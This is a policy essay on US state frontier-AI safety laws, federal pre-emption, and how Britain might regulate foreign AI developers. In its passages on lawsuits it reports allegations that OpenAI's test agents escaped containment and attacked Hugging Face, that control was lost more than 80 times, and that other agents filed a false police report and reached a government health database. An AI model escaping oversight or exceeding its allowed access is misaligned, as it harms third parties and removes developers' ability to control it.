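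Legislators chose these low figures. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to S.B. 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CCIA, a technology trade association, then used California's lower figure to argue that New York's proposed penalties were too heavy.

These laws give little direct help to people harmed by a frontier model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their frontier laws. California's S.B. 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties, but it does not expressly bar private lawsuits, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation. A private group might therefore rely on the state's general law on business practices to ask a California court to order a developer to follow S.B. 53, an argument that is plausible but untested.

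### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section that lets officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite S.B. 53, but a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so S.B. 53 could still play a part in the case.

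Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was testing and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public by saying it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total does not show how serious each case was, and some may have been trivial, but it makes the July attack harder to dismiss as a freak accident. The allegation that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety will be harder to prove.

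OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, but they could matter in court, since a judge may ask what a careful developer could realistically have done.

#### Why the older laws may suit the case better

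S.B. 53 mostly penalizes developers for failing to disclose, report or keep their commitments. A developer that tests a dangerous model in a poorly contained environment therefore violates S.B. 53 only if its own framework forbids such testing. A nuisance claim, by contrast, concerns the danger itself. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about risks too small to count as catastrophic under S.B. 53.

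The older laws also offer stronger remedies. S.B. 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties, but Bonta wants a court order to make OpenAI stop the risky activities. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests models internally, which no official in the three states can do under the frontier laws.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately. Bonta could argue for counting OpenAI's statements to its customers in a similar way, though he would have to show that the statements were likely to deceive people.

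The nuisance claim is riskier. California courts have accepted such claims against companies that promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer and warned against stretching nuisance law to cover products. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the whole public. Bonta responds that the next escape could affect anything connected to the internet.

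He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If this is right, even the attorney general of OpenAI's home state, with subpoena power, had not obtained a full list of incidents four months after the attack.

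#### Other states and private groups

States can use their general laws against AI developers without passing a frontier law. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Pennsylvania and Florida attorneys general are both Republicans, so state action against AI companies is not confined to Democrats.

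Days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another's access to an Australian government health database. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and want a court to intervene.

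The groups' hardest task may be showing that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private parties have needed to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, so the groups may be able to meet it too. They can ask for an order against the companies but not for damages.

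### Federal pre-emption

Congress can use pre-emption to set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. It can also bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no federal rules itself.

In 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. Republicans tried again later that year through the annual defense bill and failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

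#### What the executive order can do

Trump's executive order created the Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. Other agencies had to consider whether they could write federal standards that would override state law.

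An executive order cannot repeal or suspend S.B. 53 or stop Bonta from enforcing it. To block the law, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and no Act clearly does that for frontier models. The federal government could still hurt a state by withholding grants, although the state could sue if Congress had not allowed that condition on the funding.

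One likely argument is that California is unlawfully regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that effectively required out-of-state farmers to give their pigs more space if they wanted to sell pork in California. Like that law, the frontier laws apply the same terms to developers inside and outside each state.

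KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, still described a federal challenge as a possibility. Developers must obey the state laws until a court rules against those laws.

#### Lawsuits by xAI

xAI has sued over other state AI laws. In late 2025 it challenged A.B. 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, adds that it sued Colorado over that state's AI law in April 2026. In the California case, xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that developers could use the same arguments against other transparency laws, including federal ones.

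The trade secrets argument is weaker against S.B. 53, which lets companies redact their secrets. The free speech argument is more serious. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the ingredients of a food. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the companies would have to take a position on controversial subjects. S.B. 53's framework duty is more vulnerable to this argument than its basic release reports, because a company's account of what counts as an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is closer to an opinion than to a plain fact such as a release date.

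#### Bills in Congress

Congress could displace the state laws much more surely by legislating. The draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would have required audits and overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress had passed it that summer, the override would have lasted into 2029, more than a year after Illinois's audits are due to begin.

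According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. They objected partly because the states would lose authority over much besides frontier models. For frontier models alone, the draft was less one-sided, because developers would have faced federal audits while state regulation was on hold.

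The draft that senators were negotiating in September would have gone further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. None of the three states has such a duty or power. If Congress passed such a bill and funded the officials to enforce it, frontier developers could face stricter rules than before, even without the state laws. A weak or badly funded federal law would leave the public with less protection and stop states from making up the difference.

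Barmann notes that by mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think they could lead to a federal standard. A moratorium on state laws with nothing in return now looks unlikely. Democrats could still agree to pre-empt state laws in exchange for strong federal rules, but Trump can veto a bill he dislikes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

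#### How far the state laws already give way

The state laws let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state finds the federal rule strict enough. Under California's S.B. 53, a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law.

This option covers only incident reports. A developer would still need its published framework, release reports and Illinois audit even if a federal agency issued guidance on the same subjects. KPMG is unsure whether the option makes a federal challenge less likely. The option probably helps only a little, because the states decide which federal rules are good enough, and a federal government that objects to state regulation is unlikely to accept that.

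### British law and foreign companies

Parliament can make law about conduct anywhere in the world. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of a ban on smoking in the streets of Paris. British courts would have to apply the Act, but French police would not enforce it. A British frontier AI law would be much easier to justify, since foreign models affect people in Britain every day, but it would be similarly hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or assets in the country.

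American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in the United States. It risked little by refusing because it had no British office and little British business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have British offices and British business to lose, so ministers would have more ways to put pressure on them.

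#### Market access

Parliament could ban the sale or release of a model in Britain unless the developer met certain conditions, such as letting AISI test it. The Online Safety Act already lets courts order payment companies and internet providers to withdraw their services from websites that don't comply. A similar power could cut off a developer's British income by stopping British businesses from paying for its model, though some people would still reach the model through a foreign account.

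The threat works only if ministers are prepared to carry it out. British companies that had built products on the model would lose them, perhaps while foreign competitors kept theirs. A developer might reasonably guess that no prime minister would accept those losses because a document was late, but that one might if AISI considered the model dangerous.

#### Offices and staff

Google DeepMind is the frontier developer most exposed to British law because its headquarters are in London. Other American developers employ people in Britain through local companies, which own property and have directors whom a court can order to appear. Parliament could legislate to fine these companies or to make a senior manager responsible for answering a regulator's questions.

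A developer's London office may not be able to answer a regulator's questions, however. If an AI agent escapes from a test in San Francisco, the logs and the engineers who ran the test are probably there. Heavy personal penalties could also encourage companies to move the people who know most about their models out of the UK.

#### Public contracts

Ministers could use government contracts to impose requirements on AI suppliers without waiting for a new Act. A department buying an AI assistant for its civil servants could require the supplier to give AISI early access to new models and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If the supplier broke these terms, the department could end the contract.

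This would make ministers' existing requests enforceable in court, but only against companies that want government contracts. It would also become less effective as the government relied more on the supplier. Officials who use a company's model to find flaws in government software would hesitate to cancel its contract during a wave of cyber attacks.

#### Regulated customers

The AI agent clause in the cyber security bill would reach foreign developers through their British customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or data center used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. A regulator could then ask the developer for information or tests. If a developer in California ignored the request, ministers could still put pressure on the British energy company paying it.

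The hospital or power station would bear some of the burden of a dispute it had not caused. This route would also fail to cover models that a developer used only in its own laboratory, like those that attacked Hugging Face, unless that developer also supplied an essential service.

### Delays to British releases

Smith also argues that regulation is already slowing Britain's access to frontier models. The evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its researchers compiled 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each model's release in the EU and the UK with its US release, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

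Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, where this affected about 26 releases over eight years. Meta did so most often, with 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

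The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. Britain's data protection law is much like the EU's, and GovAI thinks the lower British figure probably reflects less aggressive enforcement and quicker guidance from regulators. For anyone drafting a frontier AI law, this suggests that clear guidance can prevent some delays without weakening the rules.

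Euronews (2026) quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, as saying that policymakers should consider the risk that regulation will delay access to the latest models. That is sensible, but the study does not show that a frontier safety law would cause such delays. Britain had no such law during the period studied, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed access. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of that period, and officials could not yet enforce them.

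A simple percentage also gives a minor product the same weight as a major one. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though programmers there could use it at once. The study does not measure what the public lost through any delay, or whether regulators prevented harm in the meantime.

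The reasons for the delays are less certain than the dates, because researchers working from public sources depend partly on what companies choose to say. A company may blame a regulator rather than admit its product wasn't ready. Four American companies also cannot represent all developers, particularly Chinese ones.

The trend supports Smith's argument even less. Delays generally became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no public release that companies had delayed or withheld in either market. They did find models available only to selected organizations, and American export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. They suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation, and Parliament could not remove that barrier by declining to pass a law.

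### Whether the state laws are enough for Britain

Developers usually build one version of a model for many countries. If California's law makes a company test a model more carefully, British users benefit without Parliament doing anything. Bonta's lawsuit could also help them, since an order that made OpenAI contain its agents properly would protect a hospital network in Leeds as well as one in Los Angeles.

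| Part of the state laws | What Britain gets |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and release reports | The published versions, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Combined annual figures, without company names |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing automatically |
| Illinois audits | A summary and a redacted report |
| Penalties | No money and no say in whether to sue |
| Power to stop a model | Nothing, because the state laws do not provide one |

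Britain therefore gets the documents that companies are willing to publish, while the most urgent information goes elsewhere. For example, California officials who received a report about patients injured in Manchester would have no duty to tell the British authorities.

The state laws would not help the patients get compensation either. The patients might sue the developer for negligence in an English court, but they would need to prove what had gone wrong, and much of the evidence could be in confidential files in the United States. British ministers also cannot make an American attorney general bring a case. Bonta answers to voters in California and might reasonably prioritise incidents there.

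Some developers could escape the state laws while serving Britain. A Chinese company might offer its model to British businesses but block American customers to avoid a dispute with Washington. The three states would then have little reason or ability to act. British ministers would also have no vote if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker.

The state laws weaken the case for a long British disclosure statute. Making companies write a second safety framework for Britain would add paperwork and give the public little new information. Parliament could instead require any large developer that offers a model in Britain to send AISI a copy of each incident report and internal-risk summary when it files them in the US, and of each full audit report when it receives one there. The extra cost would be small because the company would already have the documents, although the US government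 might object to sharing details that affect national security.

That would give ministers much better information but still no authority to act on it. None of the three states provides a power that Britain could use, so ministers would need a British law to guarantee AISI's access to a model before release or to stop British customers from using a dangerous one.
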